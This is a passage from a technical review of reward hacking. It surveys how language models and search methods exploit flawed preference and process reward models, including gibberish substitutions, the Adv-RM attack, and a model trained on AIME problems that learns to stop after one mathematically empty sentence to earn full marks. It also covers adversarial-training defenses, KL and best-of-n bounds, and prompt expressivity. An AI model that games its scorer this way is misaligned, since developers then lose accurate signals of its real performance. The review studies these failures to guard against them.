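| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimized, first substitution | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimized, second substitution | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

If the top-ranked model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a 26-point lead predicts that people would prefer the gibberish at odds of more than 200 billion to one. But random tokens scored badly, so the preference models don't give high scores to all unfamiliar text. The optimizer found rare high-scoring patterns among mostly low-scoring text. Some of these patterns were also fragile. With the first substitution, the opening 1,792 tokens of a response to the top-ranked model scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048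 tokens scored more than 30.

In Adv-RM, an attack that Bukharin and colleagues developed, a language model wrote the responses directly, without substitution. The attack found a different flaw in each of three preference models. The 27-billion-weight model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-weight model to long answers with random text in the middle, and the 340-billion-weight model to responses with missing punctuation. Human judges agreed that the high-scoring response was worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they checked, respectively. A large language model acting as judge agreed in only 24% of the pairs for the 70-billion-weight model, so automatic judges may miss many of the same errors. Attacks on one preference model transferred weakly or not at all to the others.

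Both attacks were designed to find errors, but ordinary training can find them too. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They predict success or mistakes rather than human preferences, but developers use them as training targets in the same way. The researchers trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult US mathematics competition, using a process reward model's score as the only reward.

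With one scorer, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 out of 1, while the language model never solved more than about 4% of the problems. With another scorer, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to stop after one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This scored well because the scorer checks for mistakes, and that sentence contains no mathematical ones.

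To separate style from content, the researchers reworded the solutions that the first scorer had rewarded, keeping the mathematics the same. Training had raised the average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43% of the gain. The experiment is evidence that scores can rise without real progress. It is weaker evidence that optimization would harm a more capable model, because this language model could solve almost none of the problems to begin with.

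Tiwari and colleagues also searched for tokens that would raise a flawed solution's score when added to it. On eight solutions that the search hadn't used, adding 100 tokens raised the first scorer's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. The average from a larger version of the same scorer rose only from 0.32 to 0.38. The average from the scorer that had given full marks to the empty sentence fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.25. A scorer's resistance to one kind of search is therefore weak evidence that it will resist another.

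### Training preference models on their own errors

Once a search has found errors, developers can add them to the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with fooling images in 2014, with mixed results. They retrained the digit classifier over 15 rounds, each time adding the latest fooling images as a separate class, but the evolutionary search kept finding new ones that reached 99.99% confidence. For the photograph classifier, one round lowered the median confidence in fooling images from 88% to 12%. People had also made 70 pictures with the same drawing method as the fooling images, and the retrained classifier recognized the method in 45 of them. This suggests it had partly learned to detect the drawing method, which would help less against an attacker who used a different one.

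Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial responses per round to a preference model's training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better. The model had 8 billion weights and was not one of the three large models they had attacked. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained against the new preference model kept improving for two to three times as many steps, although in a test with a simulated gold score, their best quality rose only slightly. Using many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. The procedure took about three times as much computing power as standard training.

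A stronger test uses attacks that the defender didn't train on. Tamber and colleagues started with responses that people had rejected and edited them, in up to 512 steps, until they outscored the preferred response. They found that protection often transferred poorly. For instance, training on small changes to the scorer's internal word vectors gave some protection against edits but did not reliably protect against inserting an unrelated sentence.

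Combining four kinds of adversarial training worked better. Simple edits, such as typing errors, succeeded 63% of the time, down from 93%, and token swaps guided by the scorer's gradients succeeded 65% of the time, down from 95%. Swaps that chose plausible words still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%, but needed an average of 83 steps instead of 49.

Making a scorer's errors harder to reach can help in training even when a thorough search still finds them. Language models trained against the more robust scorers stayed closer to their original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. In one comparison, a language model judge preferred their answers 46% of the time and those of models trained the standard way 40% of the time, with the rest tied.

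### Whether a frozen generator can reach the errors

An error in the scorer does no harm if the generator never produces the text that triggers it. Suppose a frozen language model gives each token of a 100-token gibberish string a one-in-1,000 chance. The whole string then has a probability of $10^{-300}$, so no practical amount of sampling would produce it. A prompt search could exploit the error only by finding a prompt that makes the string vastly more likely.

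None of the experiments on text scorers tested that. They either changed a language model's weights or edited the text directly, and they differed in how ordinary the text had to be.

| Experiment | What the search changed | What limited the text |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A language model's weights | No requirement to be readable, and no KL penalty |
| Bukharin and colleagues | A language model's weights | The model started as an ordinary chat model and wrote the text itself |
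| Tiwari and colleagues, training | A language model's weights | The model wrote the text itself |
| Tiwari and colleagues, added tokens | The text | A fixed number of added tokens, with no generator |
| Tamber and colleagues | The text | A real rejected response as the starting point, and at most 512 editing steps |

The objection is strong against the gibberish results, because Zhang and colleagues' substitution bypassed the language model's habit of writing fluently, which is the main thing that would keep a frozen model away from such text. Bukharin and colleagues' results also support the objection. They trained language models against each preference model by ordinary optimization, for three times as long as gave the best results. Human judges counted only 18% to 24% of the resulting responses as successful attacks, compared with 79% to 100% for Adv-RM, which is designed to search for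 the preference models' errors.

The objection is much weaker for errors that fluent or simple text can trigger. A chat model can repeat a question, leave out punctuation or write one empty opening sentence if a prompt asks it to. Optimizing plain-language prompts against scorers that mistakenly reward these outputs could plausibly find such instructions, and the frozen model would be working normally when it followed them.

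A frozen generator can also produce things that its training data don't contain. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs cut into quarters and reassembled in random order. They then optimized the input code of a frozen generator trained only on ordinary photographs, and it produced cut-up objects. This wasn't an exploit, because the classifier had been trained on similar images and correctly favoured these.

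## The view that the change in outputs matters, not what was optimized

A user receives only a model's outputs. If a new prompt, a round of training and a best-of-n filter all produced the same distribution of answers, the average proxy score and average true quality would also be the same. Wahi's framework therefore treats changing weights, selecting among samples and rewriting prompts as three ways of changing one output distribution. On this view, a method's risk depends on which changes it can make to that distribution and whether the proxy score is inaccurate for the outputs that become more common, so optimizing the input while keeping the weights fixed is neither safe nor dangerous in itself.

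### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wahi takes the common cause of reward hacking from a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Their Proxy Compression Hypothesis attributes it to three forces:

- **Compression.** A scorer reduces many qualities, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one can then receive the same score.
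- **Amplification.** Optimization makes outputs that were rare but overrated common.
- **Co-adaptation.** Developers repair the scorer, the model adapts to the repair, and the two can settle on errors that neither exposes.

A prompt search can exploit a fixed scorer through compression and amplification alone. Best-of-n requires no learning, since a single round of selection can pick an answer that the scorer overrates.

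Wang and colleagues overstate their case when they call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimizing a compressed objective. A score that is always 10 points too high is wrong about every output but still ranks them correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Wahi uses this case to show that the size of a scorer's errors matters less than whether they favour the outputs that a search will select.

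### The proxy gap and two propositions

Let $\pi$ be the distribution of outputs that a whole system produces, whatever mixture of weights, prompt and selection lies behind it. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be its average proxy score and $J(\pi)$ its average true quality, measured on the same scale. The proxy gap is the amount by which the scorer overestimates the system:

$$g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)$$

Wahi measures distance from the original system, $d(\pi,\pi_0)$, as the KL divergence averaged over tasks, and proves two propositions.

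The first assumes an error envelope, a non-decreasing ceiling $\varepsilon(d)$ on the size of the gap at distance $d$. If a method can't move outputs further than $D$, its gap can't exceed $\varepsilon(D)$, because any distribution it can produce is at some distance $d \le D$, where the gap is at most $\varepsilon(d) \le \varepsilon(D)$.

The second compares two methods. If one method can produce every output distribution that the other can, its largest possible gap is at least as big, because the maximum over a set can't be smaller than the maximum over part of it. So if training can reproduce the effect of any prompt, the worst case for training is at least as bad as the worst case for prompting.

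Both proofs are elementary, and the results show what is possible, not what a search will find. A prompt optimizer might quickly find an exploit that a training run with far more freedom never finds. We also can't use the first proposition to rank methods, because a higher ceiling doesn't imply a larger gap.

### How much a KL limit guarantees

If the scorer's errors are limited in size, there is a concrete version of the envelope. Suppose that the proxy score minus the true quality always lies within a range of width $w$. Then

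$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\;\le\; w\sqrt{\frac{d(\pi,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

The change in the average error can't exceed $w$ times the share of probability that moves between outputs. That share is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, by Pinsker's inequality.

The earlier prompt raised the share of long answers from 10% to 50%, a divergence of 0.51 nats. If the scorer overrates long answers by 0.3 and scores short ones correctly, then $w=0.3$ and the bound allows the gap to grow by up to $0.3\times\sqrt{0.51/2}\approx 0.15$. The gap actually grows by $0.3\times 0.4=0.12$, since 40% of the probability moves from short answers to long ones.

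The square root reaches 1 at 2 nats, and from there on the bound adds nothing to the assumption that errors fit within a range of $w$. Best-of-n sampling typically passes that point with about 20 samples. The bound also limits only how much the scorer's overestimate can grow, so true quality can still fall while the overestimate stays within the limit.

The bound helps only if the width $w$ is reasonably small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls slowly as their size grows, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with no more true quality than the original model, even under a KL penalty. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing and scores 10,000 points too high. Raising its probability to one in 1,000 adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence but about 10 points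 to the average score. When errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit in the paper's model. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, though they expect that future sources of reward could have heavy ones.

### Why distance doesn't rank methods

Wahi gives a small counterexample to the idea that the method that moves outputs further is more exploitable. It has three outputs, all with a true quality of 0. The scorer wrongly gives output 2 a score of 1, so the proxy gap equals the probability of output 2.

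| Distribution | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from original | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| "Far" method | 0.700 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| "Near" method | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

Each method can also leave the model unchanged, so the far method's largest possible gap is its starting gap of 1/3. The near method can reach a gap of 0.4 with about a twentieth of the divergence, because it moves probability towards the scorer's error, while the far method moves probability away from it.

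A second example has five outputs and two faulty proxy scorers. Proxy A overrates two rare, poor outputs, while proxy B overrates the most common output, which is worthless.

| Output | Original probability | True quality | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

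The average true quality starts at 0.31. Wahi compares three ways of raising the proxy score. Flexible optimization reweights each output by $e^{\lambda \hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is its proxy score and $\lambda$ goes up to 20, and stands in for training. Selection is best-of-n with up to 4,096 samples. Limited conditioning, which stands in for a prompt, has a single dial $t$ between −2 and 2. It multiplies the probabilities of a to e by $e^{tf}$, with $f=(-1,\,0,\,1,\,1.5,\,2)$, so the dial can only shift probability towards one end of the list or the other. These are the resulting levels of true quality:

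| Method | Proxy A: peak | Proxy A: strongest setting | Proxy B: strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible optimization | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited conditioning | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under proxy A, selection does best with eight samples. With thousands, it almost always returns output e, which has a true quality of 0.1. Limited conditioning can't produce e that often, because even at its furthest setting the dial gives e only an 11% probability.

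Under proxy B the limit gives almost no protection. Turning the dial the other way raises the worthless output a from 50% to 92%, and the average proxy score reaches 0.87. Selecting the better-scoring of just two samples already lowers true quality from 0.31 to 0.18. The harmful dial setting is also closer to the original model (0.44 nats) than the helpful setting under proxy A (1.22 nats).

A limited input is therefore protected from errors in outputs that it can't make common, but not from errors in ordinary outputs. This applies to real prompts only to the extent that they are limited too. A real prompt can vary in more ways than a single dial, and an instruction that described output e directly might produce it every time.

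### The best-of-n bound

For selection, the number of samples does limit how far outputs can move. The limit comes from ranking the model's outputs by proxy score and giving each a position $u$ between 0 and 1. One random output has a uniformly distributed position, and the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

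The formula gives 1.4 nats for 10 samples, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. Researchers, including Gao and colleagues, long treated it as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer prefers 1. Selection can at most return 1 every time, a divergence of $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases.

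The formula is accurate when the samples are unlikely to include the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues show that it overstates the divergence by at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely output. If no complete output has a probability above one in a billion, the overstatement for 1,000 samples is at most 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore a good approximation for long, varied text, but a poor one for short answers that the model is very likely to produce.

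The bound limits the distance from whatever generator supplies the samples. If someone has already optimized the prompt, the bound doesn't limit the distance from the model's behaviour under the old prompt. Adding the distance between the model's behaviour under the two prompts doesn't give a valid bound either, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose a new prompt raises an exploit's probability from one in 10,000 to one in 100 per sample. The chance that best-of-100 finds the exploit then rises from about 1% to 63%.

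### Whether equal distances have equal effects

If only the change in outputs matters, selection and training should produce similar results when they change outputs in the same way. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, for long outputs and a suitable number of samples, best-of-n selection approaches the best solution to KL-penalized training. The proof applies to a simplified language model that chooses each token independently of the others.

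Real training falls short of that solution. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the highest reward available at each KL distance. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best model $\pi^*$ satisfies $\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)=r/\beta-\log Z$. Averaging this equation under $\pi^*$ and under $\pi_0$, then subtracting, gives the exact gain in reward:

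$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]=\beta\,\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The researchers also show how to estimate this limit from samples of the original model, before any training. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to the limit, while two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well below it at the same KL distance.

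Gao and colleagues found a similar difference for overoptimization. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n before true quality peaked and then fell. Some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a lot. They therefore advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimization between methods. The two methods' results were more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

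These results support Wahi's claim that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, so a developer can't estimate a new prompt's risk by looking up its KL divergence on a curve made with best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues found that their scaling law fitted best-of-n and exponential weighting about equally well, but both procedures reweighted the same pool of samples, which makes them much easier to compare than selection and an optimized prompt.

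### Curve shapes and hedging

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* analyses how the true quality of the selected output changes as selection gets stronger. Its main theorem is that this quality changes direction at most once, which leaves only the four curve shapes described earlier.

The researchers' own example has a simple formula. Let $u$ be an output's position in the proxy ranking, and let its true quality be proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$. Quality then peaks at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the very top. The average quality of the best of $n$ is proportional to

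$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}$$

If the best possible output has a quality of 1, a single sample averages 0.19, the best of 12 averages 0.68 and the best of 80 averages 0.32.

The theorem fails for some bounded measures of quality, although it is stated for all of them. Suppose that outputs in the lower half of the proxy ranking are bad, those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are good, those from the 99th to the 99.99th are bad, and the few above that are good. A single sample is good 49% of the time, the highest-ranked of five 92% of the time, the highest-ranked of 500 only 6% of the time, and the highest-ranked of 100,000 almost always. Quality therefore turns twice as the number of samples grows, rising, falling and then rising again. The theorem holds if quality turns at most once along the proxy ranking, as it does in the researchers' example. Without that condition, a developer who has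 found one peak can't rule out later turns.

The proposed remedy is to stop at the peak, which the researchers call hedging. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the point where stronger selection no longer raises true quality. It can tune three methods:

- **Best-of-n**, by choosing the number of samples.
- **Soft best-of-n**, which picks an output at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, by choosing $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ makes the choice nearly random, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n.
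- **Best-of-Poisson**, which draws a random number of samples and keeps the best, by choosing the average number. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 summaries of a Reddit post and altered the proxy so that its scores were wrong only for the top 5%. With about 50 or more samples, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained small preference models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one. Tuned soft selection reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as the number of samples grew. In some runs, the proxy's scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, and not selecting at all worked best.

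Hedging therefore mostly prevents a loss, and it requires some true scores to find the peak. Developers can get a limited number of these, for example from a more expensive judge, but the calibration is only as good as that judge. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead separates the number of samples from a second setting that controls how far the result may differ from the original model, and proves that performance then no longer falls as samples are added.

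*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested soft selection in robotics, using scorers with known faults. A frozen model turned camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It proposed up to 75 short movement sequences at a time, and a physics simulator chose among them. The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the simulator, such as misplaced objects or an arm that responded too strongly.

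Selection still helped on average. Across 60 simulated task settings, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the faulty simulators and to 49.8% with an accurate one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the faulty simulators and to 4.5% with the accurate one. But the simulator's blind spots mattered more as the number of candidates grew. In one analysis, the number of unsafe choices that the simulator had predicted to be safe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No filter based on the simulator's own predictions could have removed these choices.

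Soft selection raised safe completion by about four percentage points when the arm's response had either of two errors, and by about one point when objects were misplaced. Khattar and colleagues found that no single selection strength worked best for every kind of error. These were all failures of the scorer, since the frozen model received only ordinary images and instructions.

### What the framework leaves unmeasured

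Wahi's first proposition is useful only if a developer knows how far a method can move the outputs and how large the scorer's errors are at that distance, and both are largely unknown for prompts.

A cap on prompt length makes the number of possible prompts finite, but doesn't usefully limit the KL divergence they can cause. Caps on editing are also a poor substitute, because one edit can replace a large block of text and many small edits can add up. A developer can measure the change in outputs directly, but this requires the model's token probabilities, which hosting companies don't always provide. Estimates for long outputs can also be noisy.

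The error envelope is even harder to measure, and nobody has done so for a real scorer. The curves from Gao and colleagues and from Aouad and colleagues show the gap only along the paths their optimizers took to raise the proxy score. An envelope has to cover every output distribution at a given distance, including those that a deliberate attack would find.

There is also little evidence specific to prompts. Wahi reports no new experiments on language models, and the five-output example is a calculation with invented numbers. In the main real case, a rewritten prompt raised a judge's pass rate without finding more defects. This shows that prompt search can exploit a scorer, but the case includes no comparison with training or selection on the same task. The framework is best read as a list of what a fair comparison would have to measure.

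### Where the three views disagree

On all three views, a search can exploit a faulty scorer. They differ most on how much an input can change a frozen model's outputs. If conditioning only selects among behaviours in the training data, a search should rarely produce anything much stranger than the data. If the model's responses to unfamiliar inputs are arbitrary, a strong optimizer should be able to produce outputs that ordinary sampling never would. Under Wahi's framework, the answer depends on the model and the kind of input, so there is no general prediction.

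A related disagreement is whether keeping inputs ordinary also keeps outputs ordinary. Marks's argument relies on this, at least for conditions that the model has often seen. On the adversarial view, the protection should weaken as the search compares more inputs, even if each looks normal. In Wahi's framework, even ordinary outputs can be bad, because the scorer may misjudge them.

The views also give different reasons to care whether people can read the input a search finds. One reason is that a readable request is more likely than an unreadable string to resemble something in the training data. Wahi values readable prompts because people can inspect them, compare versions and undo changes. But a reviewer who understands every word of a prompt may still fail to predict what the model will do with it.

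## How much of a model's behaviour its input can reach

Weight training can in principle reproduce the effect of any input, but some weight changes may have effects that no input can produce. A search over inputs can't find an exploit that requires such a change, however faulty the scorer is.

### How a prefix acts inside attention

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from the tokens it can see. The token being updated has a query vector $q$, and each visible token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The weight on $v_j$ is proportional to $e^{q\cdot k_j}$, ignoring a scaling constant in the exponent. A soft prompt adds tokens at the input, while prefix-tuning puts trained keys and values directly into every layer.

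Within one layer, the added tokens bring new terms into the average and leave the other exponentials unchanged. Let $o$ be the token's result without the prefix, $o_P$ the average over the prefix alone, and $m$ the share of attention that the prefix takes. The new result is

$$o'=(1-m)\,o+m\,o_P$$

Suppose a token gives 75% of its attention to a word with value 4 and 25% to a word with value 0, so its result is 3. If a prefix with value 10 is added and takes half the attention, the two words' shares fall to 37.5% and 12.5%, and the result rises to 6.5. The first word still gets three times as much attention as the second.

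Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr and Adel Bibi analysed prefixes this way in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2024). In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) interpret such analyses as suggesting that a prefix often elicits abilities a model already has rather than rewriting its computation. The restriction is strongest within a single layer. In a deep network, the next layer computes its queries and keys from the changed results, so a prefix can alter the proportions of attention in later layers.

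In *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), Xiang Lisa Li and Percy Liang found that tuning vectors only at the input did significantly worse than tuning them in every layer. They rank ordinary text below both in expressive power.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on prompting without looking inside the network. It treats a pretrained model as a Bayesian predictor over its training data and a prompt as evidence that conditions the predictor. For some tasks, no prompt can then be optimal, and the weights have to change. Suppose a model has learned to predict tosses of coins whose biases were spread evenly from 0 to 1. A prompt with 70 heads in 100 tosses makes it predict as if the coin lands heads about 70% of the time. But no sequence of tosses makes it predict as if the coin's bias must be either 20% or 80%, because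 tosses that rule out the biases in between also rule out at least one of those two.

### A task that no soft prompt can memorize

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, built a two-example task that no soft prompt, however long, can solve. Each example is two tokens long. The examples start with different tokens but end with the same one, and the model has to give a different answer at that shared token for each example.

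The proof concerns a transformer with one layer, in which attention feeds a small network, the MLP, that processes each token separately. The first text pushes the shared token's attention result in a direction $c_1$, and the second pushes it in a perpendicular direction $c_2$. The correct answers require neither push, so the prompt has to cancel $c_1$ in the first example, and in the second it has to cancel $c_2$ while contributing nothing along $c_1$. But the prompt's contribution, $o_P$, depends only on the prompt and the shared token, so it points the same way in both examples and only its size can differ. Adding more vectors to the prompt doesn't help, because they still average to a single $o_P$. Nor can the prompt simply outweigh both texts, because the model would then give nearly the same answer to both.

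Changing the MLP's weights solves the task easily, because the two attention results differ and the MLP can learn to map each one to its own answer. When Wang and colleagues tried this with tokens of 10 numbers each, lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error beyond a certain point, while tuning the MLP reduced it almost to zero. So did LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small matrix update to add to them.

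For networks with more layers, their proof needs further conditions, including a cap on the size of the prompt's vectors. But when they tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, its vectors kept getting larger until the training loss levelled off. Tuned soft prompts typically end up larger than the embeddings of the text they accompany, so a search can reach more behaviours by moving away from ordinary inputs.

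The two-example task is impossible because the same token needs a different correction in each text. This limit offers little protection against reward hacking, since exploits such as leaving out punctuation or repeating the question need much the same behaviour on every text.

### Universal approximation

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that seems to suggest the opposite. A single frozen transformer can approximate every function whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate, if each function gets its own soft prompt.

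The construction uses the prompt as an index. Suppose the input and output are both single numbers between 0 and 1, rounded to tenths. With 10 possible inputs and 10 possible outputs for each, there are $10^{10}$ functions, and a prompt of 10 digits can specify any of them by listing one output for each input. A transformer built for this purpose reads the prompt, looks up the function and applies it. Rounding to hundredths requires 100 entries, and an input of two numbers at that precision requires 10,000, so the length of the prompt grows exponentially with the number of values in the input.

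Petrov and colleagues later reduced the size of the network required. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) recounts their finding that one attention head per layer is enough if the number of layers grows in proportion to the length of the text.

These proofs use specially chosen weights, which ordinary training might never produce. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed that requirement in August 2026. Their transformer has one attention layer with random weights and no training at all. To approximate a function $f$, they take $n$ sample points $x_i$ with known values $y_i$ and aim for a weighted average that favours the points nearest to the input $x$:

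$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2}}$$

The width $h$ sets how near a point must be to count. Attention already computes an average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai only have to solve linear equations to find prompt vectors that produce these weights, with one vector per sample point. For functions of the kind described above, the squared error shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of vectors and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many vectors when $d=1$, and 64 times as many when $d=10$.

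A random network has learned nothing, so the prompt supplies all the information about $f$. An input can therefore do more than select among behaviours a model has learned, although this takes a long soft prompt made of very precise numbers.

### Why both kinds of result can hold

The theorems concern different models and tasks.

| Result | Frozen model | Task | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit (Wang and colleagues) | One layer, under mild conditions | Exact answers to two texts that share their last token | Any length |
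| Universality (Wang and colleagues) | Many layers, built for the purpose | Any function with a bounded rate of change, to a chosen error | Long enough to index every function |
| Universality (Hsu and Lai) | One layer, random weights | A function of a single input token, to a chosen error | One vector per sample point |

The two one-layer results are compatible because the random transformer receives a single input token, so the prompt has no other text to counteract. Hsu and Lai make the token's attention to itself almost vanish. In the two-example task, suppressing the text this way would remove the only information that distinguishes the examples.

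Real prompts also have limited length and precision. The five-vector soft prompt that Lester and colleagues tuned holds about 41 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. A 100-token text prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds at most about 1,600 bits. Neither can hold a table of answers to every possible question, but 1,600 bits is enough for an instruction to stop after one sentence.

Even when a suitable prompt exists, a search may not find it. Hsu and Lai calculate their prompt from known values of the function, whereas an optimizer working against a preference model receives only scores for the outputs it has tried. Abbasi and Hooshmand also warn that approximation guarantees for prefixes don't imply that training can learn those prefixes.

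Experiments confirm that a prefix's performance depends on more than how much of the model's behaviour it can reach. Li and Liang found that longer prefixes improved performance up to 200 vectors for summarization and 10 for describing tables, after which performance fell slightly. Xu and colleagues tested prefixes of the same kind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Prefixes trained to imitate worked solutions had an average accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 67.4% for those trained with reinforcement learning.

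### Small signals trained by reinforcement learning

Several research groups have frozen a model and used reinforcement learning to train only a small set of added vectors. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues added one steering vector to the output of each layer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in a marked box and 0 otherwise. In *Label-Free Steering* (2026), Vakada, Li and Ji trained similar vectors without an answer key. They sampled many answers to each problem, treated the most common one as correct and rewarded agreement with it. Xu and colleagues trained two soft prompts, rewarding correct answers and adding a small bonus when a classifier could identify which prompt had produced a response.

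The table compares these signals with reinforcement learning on all the weights. GSM8K and MATH are sets of maths problems, and MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Study | Model and test | Numbers trained | Frozen model | Small signal | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinii and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 131,072 | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Sinii and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 43,008 | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
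| Sinii and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 43,008 | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Vakada and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 100,352 | 45.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Vakada and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 100,352 | 56.0% | 79.5% | 83.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | about 130,000 | 30.0% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | about 200,000 | 33.7% | 41.0% | 65.3% |

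The counts for the soft prompts are estimates based on the assumption that each prompt keeps the length of the two-sentence instruction it started from, about 25 tokens.

The steering vectors recovered most of the gain from full training, while the soft prompts recovered between about a quarter and two-thirds. This fits the ranking of signals by where they enter the network, though the studies also differed in models and training. Some of the largest gains may have simple causes. For example, a model that starts at 1.5% may fail mostly because it doesn't put its answer in the required box, which a constant vector can plausibly correct.

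Full training could also make more use of a better reward. When Vakada and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the real answers, training all the weights reached 87.9% accuracy, while training only the vectors reached 75.5%. Memorization may explain part of the difference, because they trained and tested on the same 500 problems. But the vectors trained without an answer key had learned something general, since they raised accuracy on 4,500 other problems from 46.3% to 70.9%.

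The number of trained values is a poor measure of how much an intervention can change a model's behaviour. Vakada and colleagues tested another kind of intervention, with 100,352 values, which adjusted the output of every second layer according to its content. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average accuracy peaked at 71.9% but fell to 61.6% by the end of training, with large differences between runs. They also trained a vector in each of nine layers, one layer at a time. The layers where the reward's gradient was strongest gave the highest accuracy, although every vector was the same size.

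The closest match to full training comes from image generation. In November 2026, Meral, Oktay and colleagues reported in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* that steering vectors alone could produce larger gains than training the weights. They froze Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained 188 vectors with 288,768 numbers in total. The vectors vary between layers and stages of sampling but are the same for every prompt. One reward measured whether requested text appeared correctly in the image, and the other was PickScore, a preference model trained on people's choices between images.

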